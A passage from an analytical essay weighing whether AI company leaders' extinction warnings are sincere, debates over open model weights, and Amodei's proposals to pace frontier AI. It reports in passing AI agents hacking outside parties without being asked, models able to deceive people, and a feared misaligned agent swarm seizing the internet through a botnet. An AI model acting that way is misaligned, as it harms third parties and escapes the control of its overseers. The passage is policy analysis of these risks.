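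This is close to what Amodei proposed in September 2026, when he asked industry and democratic governments to govern the pace of AI together and asked the United States to seek coordination with China. He was already hiring people to work on the risk of a race in 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit and had no shares to sell. That makes it harder to argue that he invented the fear to help Anthropic's share sale. He may still hold the belief sincerely but emphasise it more now because it has become useful to him.

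Statements made after he founded Anthropic are much less helpful. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, also thinks the company has been consistent since 2021, but draws the opposite conclusion, that existential risk "is the product".

The argument gets thinner for the other leaders:

- Altman's 2015 blog post on the danger, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, is older than OpenAI by only months, because he co-founded the company in the same year. A sceptic could call it groundwork.
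- Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, before he helped to found OpenAI. His early record is about as good as Amodei's. In 2023, though, he signed the letter asking for a pause and announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.
- Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and has run it ever since, so there is hardly a "before" to look at. By the time he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023, Google had owned his laboratory for nine years.
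- Zuckerberg called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible" in 2017. The danger he describes now is a small group of gatekeepers, so Alexander's argument doesn't apply to him at all.

### Whether the plot would be foolish

Meta needs investors, engineers and customers as much as Anthropic does, and Zuckerberg has courted them without telling them that AI might kill everyone. If talk of extinction were an obvious way to make money, more executives would probably use it. Such talk also invites governments to restrict what the company sells.

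David Krueger, one of the researchers behind the 25 interviews, told Canadian members of parliament that the claim that the warnings are a corporate PR stunt is "demonstrably false", because the concerns are decades older than the companies (testimony on openparliament.ca). He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thinks they are mostly desperate. In his view, they believe they are a few years away from building something that scares them, and would like somebody to step in and defuse the race.

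Still, "it would be stupid" is a poor reason to think a company hasn't done something. Serazio's version of the advertising charge requires only that the warnings work as advertising, whether or not anyone planned it. Alarm may also hurt the companies less than one would expect, since people can evidently fear a product and keep using it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) discusses an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

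A September 2026 interview, recounted by one of Amodei's critics, is better evidence against the charge of hype. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation, and then called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". Soares complains that Amodei plays down the danger when someone asks him directly. That is a problem for Amodei's candour, but a man who was using extinction to sell software would surely have said yes.

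### The people who left, and the people who stayed

Some employees have risked money over their warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity, according to Alexander. OpenAI withdrew the threat after journalists reported on it, so he did not lose the equity. He now runs a non-profit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

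Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, resigned on 8 September 2026. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity. The sum depends on how many of his shares he already owned outright, but he left ten weeks before Anthropic went public, which would be an odd time to leave if he were motivated by money.

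These departures are strong evidence that Kokotajlo and Coxon meant what they said, but only indirect evidence about their former bosses. Coxon's remark that the colleagues he left behind believe in the danger may matter more than his departure. He has broken with the company and is attacking it, so he has little reason to vouch for the sincerity of the people there, and his testimony deserves more weight than a spokesperson's.

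Several people who did not resign, including Hubinger, have said much the same. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, as saying that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the July appeal for tools to slow AI down. Most of the people who made that appeal went back to work the next day.

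Alexander counts dozens of people who have left over the danger, far fewer than the number who signed the appeal. An employee might stay because they think working on a safety team does more good than leaving the job unfilled, or because they are waiting for shares to vest, so staying is weak evidence either way. Still, a worried employee who finds the company's conduct intolerable can leave, and most worried employees have not.

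### Calvin's nine items

A draft AI bill of Anthropic's leaked and drew a backlash. On 19 October Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that the company's response was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He was in effect asking Amodei to account for Anthropic's conduct as a whole, and two days later Amodei answered at length on X.

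Calvin wanted to know what sort of company Anthropic is. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, summarised his evidence in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026):

1. Anthropic has a team designing its own chips.
2. It has made deals for $500 billion of compute.
3. Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks.
4. It spends massive amounts of its compute on speeding up AI research.
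5. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, and dropped promises to slow down or stop alone if it could not give enough assurance about risk.
6. It was the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.
7. It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked this back.
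8. It commented, after the White House announced an accord on superintelligence, that "you can't do safety from second place".
9. It gave Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the executive branch to block an AI company's systems.

The chips, the compute and the automated research are expensive, but Anthropic expects a return on them. Any ambitious company would make the same investments, and so would a sincere one that believed it had to stay at the frontier. The investments are therefore not evidence of whether Anthropic is sincere. Amodei called them ordinary business that predated his call to pace the frontier. The timing is a weak defence, since Anthropic could have cut back after September. The investments raise a worry about loss of control, because people may find it hard to supervise AI that does more and more of the work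 of improving AI.

Calvin's other items are more revealing, because staying at the frontier doesn't require a company to play down a hacking incident to Congress. A self-interested company would have been happy to do all of these things, since none was a sacrifice, though some ended in embarrassment. A sincere company might have dropped the promise to stop unilaterally if it thought careless rivals would carry on. Most of these items concern loss of control. The draft bill also concerns concentration of power, because it affects who could overrule an AI company.

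Amodei defended the rewritten policy and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better, and took responsibility for them. Mowshowitz took him to mean that this was not obviously too many mistakes, since a company that makes many decisions should not aim for zero errors.

### Amodei's nine costly acts

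Amodei then argued that over the same year Anthropic had done nine things that helped safety but hurt the company commercially, and that these far outweighed the items on Calvin's list. The entries in the third column below are judgements, and a reader could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| What Anthropic did | What it cost | Would a purely self-interested company have done it? | Worry it addresses |
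|---|---|---|---|
| Backed SB 53, California's AI safety law, and argued for a stronger version | Political goodwill at a time when regulation was unpopular | Possibly, if it could meet the requirements easily | Misuse and loss of control |
| Put very strict biological safeguards on its models | Frustrated biologists, and rivals who use this to win customers | Probably milder ones | Misuse |
| Kept its Mythos-class models from general release from February to June | A "significant chunk" of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | Perhaps a shorter delay, to avoid blame for cyberattacks | Misuse |
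| Published Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Little | Yes | Several |
| Clashed with the US Department of War | Good relations with a powerful customer | Probably not | Concentration of power |
| Supported export controls | Some goodwill in the industry | Yes, because controls hold back Chinese rivals | Concentration of power |
| Refused to sell to companies under Chinese control | Revenue | Probably not, unless it feared distillation | Concentration of power |
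| Published extensive reports on its models and their risks | Staff time, and material for critics | Probably shorter ones | Loss of control |
| Contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | A large block of shares | Perhaps a smaller gift, for goodwill before a share sale | Concentration of power |

The delayed release, the refused customers and the quarrel with the Department of War are the most persuasive evidence, because each meant giving up something that a company interested only in profit would have wanted to keep. The essay and the export controls add very little. Amodei himself pointed out that people could suggest an ulterior motive for every item.

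Mowshowitz agreed that the acts had hurt Anthropic a lot, and he didn't think any of them was a scheme. But he thought that in several cases the company had to act as it did for other legitimate reasons, which weren't always obvious to the public. If he is right, those cases are weaker evidence that the leaders mean what they say.

The two lists also barely overlap. Most of Amodei's acts keep people from misusing Claude or keep frontier AI away from China. Calvin's main complaint is that Anthropic is racing to build AI that improves AI, and little on Amodei's list addresses that beyond the published reports and SB 53. A company could care sincerely about bioweapons and Chinese power and still be reckless about losing control of AI. Anthropic has since begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access much like an employee's, which gives Amodei one more item that addresses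 Calvin's worry more directly.

Mowshowitz called Anthropic "a frustrating company". In his view, it sometimes makes real sacrifices to do admirable things and sometimes does deeply disappointing ones, and it could be the best of the available companies without being good enough.

### The race to the top

Amodei's answer to Calvin rested on a strategy he calls the race to the top. A company builds AI carefully and publishes its safety methods, and competitive pressure then pushes the others to match it. In his November essay, he wrote that when someone joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he said, those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the press can exert similar pressure.

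He admits that the strategy has a drawback. It works best if the careful company is in the lead, but a careful company that leads also speeds up the whole field. To judge whether the strategy is worthwhile, we would need to know how much safer Anthropic has made its rivals and how much it has sped them up. *Two Anthropics*, an essay on the company's business, points out that similar safety frameworks at other laboratories don't prove Anthropic's influence, because all the laboratories were under the same regulatory pressure. Amodei's recruitment story is more specific evidence, but it is his own account.

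In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) accepted that Anthropic had probably improved some of its competitors' practices and that commercial success gives it political influence, but thought its plan deeply flawed. As CA23 understood it, Anthropic intends to race to build the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead to do alignment research before going further. The plan depends on that lead, which CA23 expected to be less than a month. Amodei believes that Anthropic had a lead of several months early in 2026 but gave up a good part of it by holding back Mythos. By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

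Soares left open whether it can be moral to build something that threatens everyone because one expects to do it more safely than the competition. But he insisted that anyone who builds it must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary, and he thinks Anthropic has not. Amodei could point to his call for pacing as an attempt to do that. Karpf was unimpressed by the call because it came from the company that was winning the race and had had two profitable quarters in a row.

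The strategy's merit depends heavily on how hard it is to make AI safe. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks very good if the job mainly takes competence and care, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that. Amodei's sincerity doesn't affect which of these is true. He wrote in November that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He may well mean it, but a sincere person can hold on to a belief for too long, especially when giving it up would mean closing a very successful business.

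## The case for publishing model weights

A leader can sincerely believe a safety warning and still be wrong to keep a model closed. The main public statement of the case for openness is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 other companies and groups published on 24 July 2026. They wrote it while Washington was considering the ban on Chinese models, but it doesn't mention China directly, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

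The signatories begin with the programmers who, in the 1980s, started publishing code for anyone to study and change. The resulting software "now supports most of the internet", and the signatories hope open weights can do the same for AI.

### The letter's arguments

The first argument is that a startup or university can build on a published model without training its own or paying frontier prices for every task. The signatories think most tasks don't need the strongest model, and want each organisation to match "the right model to the right job at the right cost". They also expect more competition, because if many firms can adapt and sell the same model, they have to compete on price and quality. They expect this competition to spread to chips, cloud services and applications.

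Customers would also have more control. A business that builds on a closed model depends on a seller who may raise the price, change the model or lose the right to offer it. Axios reported that US export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks in the summer. A model on the customer's own machines would have kept running.

These three points are hardly in dispute. Amodei accepted them in his post for Anthropic, though he thought open weights strengthened competition only "for some use cases". He rejected the letter's claims about defence and safeguards.

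The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need "access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect attacks and rehearse for them. They also write that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Published weights let many researchers look for faults and develop safeguards.

The comparison with open-source software is weakest when it comes to inspection. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and send out a correction, but nobody can read a trillion numbers that way. An outsider with the weights has to learn about the model by experiment, though the weights allow far more experiments than a closed service does.

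The signatories admit that open weights "carry real and distinct risks" because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. They don't think this justifies a ban, and they want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms".

That last phrase conflicts with the admission, because a protection that lawmakers adopt after the first demonstrated harm comes too late for the model that caused it. Waiting for evidence may still be sensible for dangers that start mild, as cyberattacks probably do, but it would be a poor way to handle a danger that first appeared as a pandemic. The signatories discuss only cyberattacks, not biological weapons or loss of control.

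### Who signed

The list of signatories kept growing, so reports differ on whether Google and OpenAI signed. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* correctly reported on the first day that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. Google and OpenAI joined the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX, but Anthropic never joined.

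The signatories ask the government for cheaper compute for startups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models, but they promise nothing themselves. Google and OpenAI could sign without publishing any model weights, so signing required about as little of them as issuing a safety warning.

OpenAI also had a practical reason to sign. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggested that OpenAI may fear the government deciding which models companies can offer. Brockman told journalists that OpenAI had worked "very closely with the government" before it released a model in June. A ban on Chinese models would have given the government much more control over which models companies can offer.

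### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Four days after the letter, Zuckerberg (2026) made a more philosophical case in the Wall Street Journal, in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, which he expanded in August into Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He rejects the hope, common in the industry, that careful engineers can build a superintelligence that is good for everyone. He thinks this is impossible in principle, because people want incompatible things and any single system would have to favour some of them over others. He would rely instead on a balance of power, in which many people direct their own AI systems and keep one another in check.

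In his thought experiment, one person with a superintelligence for cybersecurity could break into almost anything. If everyone had one, defenders would use theirs to find and repair flaws, and every system would end up more secure than it is today.

The argument depends on defence keeping up with attack. This is plausible for software, where one fix can protect millions of users who install it, but Zuckerberg is less sure about biology. He asks for "additional humility" there, wants governments to control dangerous physical materials and speed up new treatments, and says "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples emerge. In the newspaper version, he also wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on biological risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026).

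Most of the essay argues for wide access, which is different from publishing weights. Zuckerberg promises billions of people a free personal agent, and Meta could run all of these agents on its own machines. Users would have a powerful assistant, but Meta could change it or take it away. If they had the weights, they would no longer depend on Meta, but they would need somewhere to run the model. Zuckerberg accepts that compute matters to the balance, and wants Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies to build enough of it for everyone.

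He also describes how the balance could fail. An AI system that improved itself might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and end up with more power than everyone else combined. He hopes that several laboratories would reach this point at about the same time and that people would still direct most of the compute.

Platformer objected that Zuckerberg redefines safety as a question of who holds power, when people may be unable to control the systems at all. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that Zuckerberg's essay came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company. Zuckerberg answers that billions of people will use personal agents only if they trust them, so wide adoption would show that the agents are aligned with their users. This seems too optimistic, because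 people often adopt products with hidden faults. An agent that plans recipes well for a year may still do something terrible in a new situation.

### The breach at Hugging Face

The best example in favour of open weights comes from Hugging Face. When an AI agent attacked it in July, its security team first asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack. The model's safeguards blocked the request because, as the company explained, such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines to go through more than 17,000 log entries.

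In an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that attackers ignore safeguards, so defenders need the same capabilities. He said open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission" and are the fastest way to give those capabilities to everyone and "not just the biggest companies".

The episode shows that a closed model's safeguards can leave a defender without help during an emergency. It is weaker evidence that only published weights could have helped. According to Platformer, the Trump administration had made American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. Under a different rule, a closed developer could vet security teams and give them access to the full model. But vetting takes time, and a small hospital is less likely than a bank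 to be on the list when an attack begins, so Delangue's point about permission still partly holds. The attackers were OpenAI's own models, which also supports the letter's claim that closed systems can fail dangerously.

### What the signatories stand to earn

Many of the letter's signatories would earn more if models were cheap. Two goods are complements when people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as when cheaper cars lead people to buy more petrol. A model needs chips to run on, and most customers also want a data centre to house the chips and an application to work in.

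Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law firm has $100 to spend on reviewing documents. With a closed model, $30 pays for compute and $70 goes to the developer. If the model is free, the same $100 buys more than three times as much compute. The firm gets more work done and the chipmaker and cloud provider sell more, but the developer loses its $70. A company that sells document-review software also gains, because its costs fall. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, which signed the letter, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which everyone in the business would welcome.

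Nvidia has the most at stake. In the three months to 25 October, it made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres, according to NVIDIA. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) attributes $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue to the giant cloud companies and $47.5 billion to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses, the latter almost three times as much as a year earlier.

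These totals suggest why Nvidia would want more open models, though they don't show how much it earns from them. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic, both big customers of Nvidia, are trying to depend on it less, partly by building their own chips. Open models bring in other buyers. Artzi (2026) argued in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia does best when training and use are spread over many companies, "none strong enough to develop their own chips".

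In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced in September that Nvidia would pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. In the same post, he wrote that he had "coauthored" the July letter and promised that Hugging Face's users would not need Nvidia's chips. Huang resigned as chief executive in November, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia releases quarterly earnings, suggests future plans after Jensen Huang's resignation*. But Nvidia's interest in cheap models doesn't depend on who runs the company.

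When a customer runs an open-weight model on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, Microsoft earns money from renting out the computers, while the model's developer may earn nothing. Cheap models also lower the cost of the AI features in Microsoft's own software. Microsoft also resells Anthropic's closed models, so it benefits from open models but doesn't depend on them.

Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so giving a model away does little harm to its main business but a good deal of harm to rivals that depend on selling models. Yet in July 2025 Zuckerberg said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", citing the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). A year later, Meta launched Muse Spark, a closed model that people pay to use. Tom's Hardware wrote that none of the letter's first 25 signatories sold access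 to a closed frontier model, which is true only if Muse Spark does not count as a frontier model.

In August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of models that Fortune (2026) said was designed to run on a laptop. Meta also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The paid version of Muse Spark would stay closed, Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) reported. This split fits a company that wants both openness and revenue. In his essay, Zuckerberg also asks for looser rules on training data and distillation, which would especially help a company trying to catch up.

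Hugging Face had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue by July, according to *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). After the breach, Delangue predicted that AI cybersecurity would become a huge market in which open models would probably "be kings", The Next Web reported. Academics have a stake in open models too. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, called them a lifeline for academic research, including his own.

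None of this refutes the case for open weights. A motive is a reason to trust someone's word less, but some of the letter's claims can be checked without trusting anyone. A hospital can test whether it can run a downloaded model without sending patients' records elsewhere, and the result doesn't depend on Nvidia's profits. Nobody can yet check the forecast that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety", so it matters more who is making it.

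A motive can also help a reader guess what an advocate has left out. Artzi thinks the missing subject is money. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but somebody has to buy the large amounts of hardware and electricity needed to train a frontier model. If open developers distil their models from closed ones, the closed companies are paying part of that cost. The signatories want compute for startups and researchers, but they don't explain who would fund the next frontier model if customers stopped paying for the last one.

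### Gold's law

Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure and helped launch the social network Bluesky, sees that gap in funding as an advantage. On 12 September, the day Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Gold told him in *An open letter to Dario* (2026), "I believe you're being sincere", and asked him to support a different law. It would require companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public, but would exempt internal and research models. Anthropic would have to publish Fable's weights on the day it launched Fable, and OpenAI would have to do the same with Astra.

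Gold expects every other method of slowing down to end in regulatory capture. He argues that only the frontier laboratories understand the technology well enough to help write the rules, and that each incident leads to another rule that only large companies can afford to follow. The law he proposes would fit in a sentence and need no evaluators or compute thresholds.

The letter's full title ends "if you mean it, open the weights!" If Amodei supported the law, that would be very strong evidence that he means his safety warnings, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use of models that nobody else may host without its permission. But his refusal would be almost no evidence either way. He believes that powerful open-weight models may be more dangerous than closed ones, so he would refuse whether he was sincere or only wanted the money.

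Gold says little about how publishing weights would slow anyone down, but presumably it would do so by lowering prices. A developer spends heavily on training up front and recovers the money by charging much more for each token than it costs to produce. Once the weights are public, any cloud company can offer the same model without having paid for the training. These companies undercut one another until the price is only a little above the cost of running the model. The developer can't recover what it spent, and investors become reluctant to fund the next model.

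In an invented example, a model costs $10 billion to train. If the developer publishes the weights, the price falls, customers use the model three times as much, hosts charge 10% more than their costs, and the developer keeps a third of the market.

| One year of sales | Closed model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the model for customers | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| What customers pay | $25 billion | $16.5 billion |
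| Surplus over running costs, all hosts | $20 billion | $1.5 billion |
| The developer's part of that surplus | $20 billion | $0.5 billion |
| What the developer has after paying for training | $10 billion | a loss of $9.5 billion |

The closed developer can put $10 billion towards a successor, while the open one has to find investors who will accept another loss. Meanwhile, customers get three times as much work for two-thirds of the money.

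A real developer might keep more than this. It could run its own model more efficiently than other hosts do, or charge for support. It could also require commercial hosts to pay a royalty under its licence, since Gold doesn't say what the licence would have to allow. If royalties were legal, large American clouds would probably pay them, and the developer would recover much of its old margin. The law would need a clause against such royalties, so one sentence would not be enough.

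The Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai publish their weights and keep training new models, which is some evidence that the mechanism is weaker than the table suggests. However, they may spend less because they can learn from American models, and Artzi suspects that the Chinese state supports such laboratories, though he admits that outsiders can't tell how much. If that is how they keep going, publishing weights may still leave the leading company short of money, even if those close behind it can continue.

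### Ways around the law

The exemption for internal models is the most serious weakness. A laboratory could offer the public a modest model, publish its weights and keep its best model for itself. It could still make money from the best one by selling what it produces, such as finished software or designs for new drugs. It could also use that model to speed up its own AI research, which worries many of the people who want to slow down. Zuckerberg, who also favours open weights, called laboratories keeping powerful models for themselves "the most dangerous scenario".

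The word "public" would also create a loophole. When Anthropic gave Mythos to a coalition of large companies in April, it was not offering the model to the public in any ordinary sense. Under Gold's law, a developer could sell its best model by private contract to a few hundred corporations and publish nothing. Startups and universities would then have less access to the best models than they have now. Lawmakers could extend the law to every model that a company sells or uses to make money, but then somebody would have to inspect what the labs run internally. Gold wanted to avoid that kind of regulation because he expects the big companies to capture it.

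The law would also stop developers from selling a model behind safeguards. A developer that thought its new model could help someone make a weapon would have to publish the weights or give up public sales. This could slow cautious companies more than reckless ones, because a cautious company would hold the model back and earn nothing from the public, while a reckless one would publish and take the customers.

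Developers in other countries are a further problem. An American law would give foreign laboratories the weights of America's best public models on launch day, so they wouldn't need to distil them. The United States could require foreign companies to publish any model they sell there, but many Chinese developers already do that and would lose little. The law would not cover a model that a government trains in secret for its army, which Amodei's post described as possibly the most dangerous kind. Lower profit margins would not deter a state that funds such a model from taxes. In Gold's favour, slower progress at the American frontier would leave less to copy for the laboratories that depend on it. How much that helps depends on how far they could get on their own.

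Finally, companies that sell compute would profit even if models were free. In the example, the closed developer buys $15 billion of compute, $10 billion for training and $5 billion to serve customers. With published weights, hosts buy $15 billion of compute just to serve customers, so the sellers would sell just as much even if no one ever trained a successor. They would probably prefer that someone did, because a better model gives customers a reason to buy more compute.

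Nvidia could pay for a frontier model itself. At its gross margin of about 75%, it would recover the cost of a $10 billion model that it gave away if the model led to roughly $13 billion of extra chip sales, about 12% of its sales in a single quarter. It already invests in AI developers, and Forlini reported in July that it had put $5 billion into Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Google and Meta could pay for frontier models out of advertising revenue. They might spend less than OpenAI and Anthropic do today, since rivals would also benefit from anything they published. So Gold's law would probably slow the companies that depend on selling models more than it slowed frontier research, and could leave that research to a few firms made rich by other businesses.

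## The case for controlled release and binding rules

Gold hopes to slow AI without regulators because he expects the big companies to capture them. Others accept that risk because they think that some models will be too dangerous to publish and that only a government can keep every company from publishing one. They include both heads of closed AI companies and people who want those companies stopped.

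### Amodei's position on open weights

In his post for Anthropic on 27 July, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese ones. A ban would protect American AI companies from competition, he wrote, but the bad actors who worried him were "unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

He wanted the United States to do three other things:

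- Keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and crack down on smuggling. China can make few such chips itself, so Amodei thinks it can't build stronger models than America's without American chips.
- Deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would normally allow.
- Require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, and would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

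Only the tests apply directly to open weights. Amodei thinks any extra risk from openness should "emerge from testing", and he doesn't assume that open models would fail. Still, an open developer would probably find the tests harder to pass, because it can't rely on filters and has to assume that somebody will retrain the model. Amodei mentioned research on "modular training strategies" as one promising way to make open weights safer.

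The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* counts his wish to let the government block models that fail independent tests as an open-source restriction. That is fair for the strongest open models, which the rule would likely restrict unless somebody finds safeguards that survive retraining, but unfair for weaker models, which the rule would leave alone.

Amodei rejected the open-weights letter's claims that published weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus. Defending against it would take years, even if the effort went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of Covid-19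 vaccines.

He wanted rigorous testing before release to settle such questions, but testing can settle only part of this one. A laboratory can measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker, but the signatories' claim also depends on how much it would help thousands of hospitals and vaccine makers to respond, which is hard to measure in a laboratory.

Amodei also admitted that testing would have to be global to work, since a Chinese laboratory could publish a model that the US government had blocked. He thought China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would hurt it too.

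### The two pacing essays

Amodei used to ask for transparency first and binding rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected that California took almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass a fairly light transparency law. It argued that if his warnings were right, he should already have been pushing for stronger rules.

By June 2026, Amodei was calling for binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that Mythos had proved AI models to be tools of "global and national strategic consequence". *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) summarised his proposals as outside testing of models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and a government power to block or reverse a release. The tests would look for unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up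 the other dangers. Nobody can recall published weights, so for open models the scheme depends entirely on testing before release.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked the companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI was getting much better at building the next generation of AI, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

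He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because studying alignment in the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan began with embedded evaluators, who would have the right to publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Frontier companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could admit evaluators on its own, but an agreement between competitors to slow down might break antitrust law, as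 Felstead (2026) had warned on the legal site Lawfare in June. Amodei accepted that some coordination would need government support.

The plan also depends on America's lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). A slowdown of a year or two could use up the whole lead. Anthropic has argued that enforcing chip export controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would roughly cover the slowdown. But a company could also use a longer lead to race further ahead, so Amodei needs a rule that makes companies use it for safety.

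On 30 November, Amodei proposed such a rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law for frontier AI companies. He again rejected stopping or pausing AI as neither feasible nor desirable. Under the law, companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's release or its internal use. After training a significantly stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government could also stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until their safety had improved to match.

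He wanted this law to be a minimum that states could exceed, and he didn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both points, though he still thinks Anthropic's own safety standard is "woefully inadequate". Letting states go further is a marked change from Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which would have overridden significant parts of state law.

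Anthropic also announced experiments of its own, including a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research and a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026), who works at Kokotajlo's non-profit, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the proposed legal waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improved model. By the same estimates, Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if kept up throughout, and the six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

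These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. His main disagreement with Amodei is about how long it will take to learn to make superintelligence safe. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Waiting periods and chip controls could provide the one or two years that Amodei thinks would help greatly, but if Lifland is right, they would only slightly postpone the same danger.

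### Hassabis, Altman and the search for a yardstick

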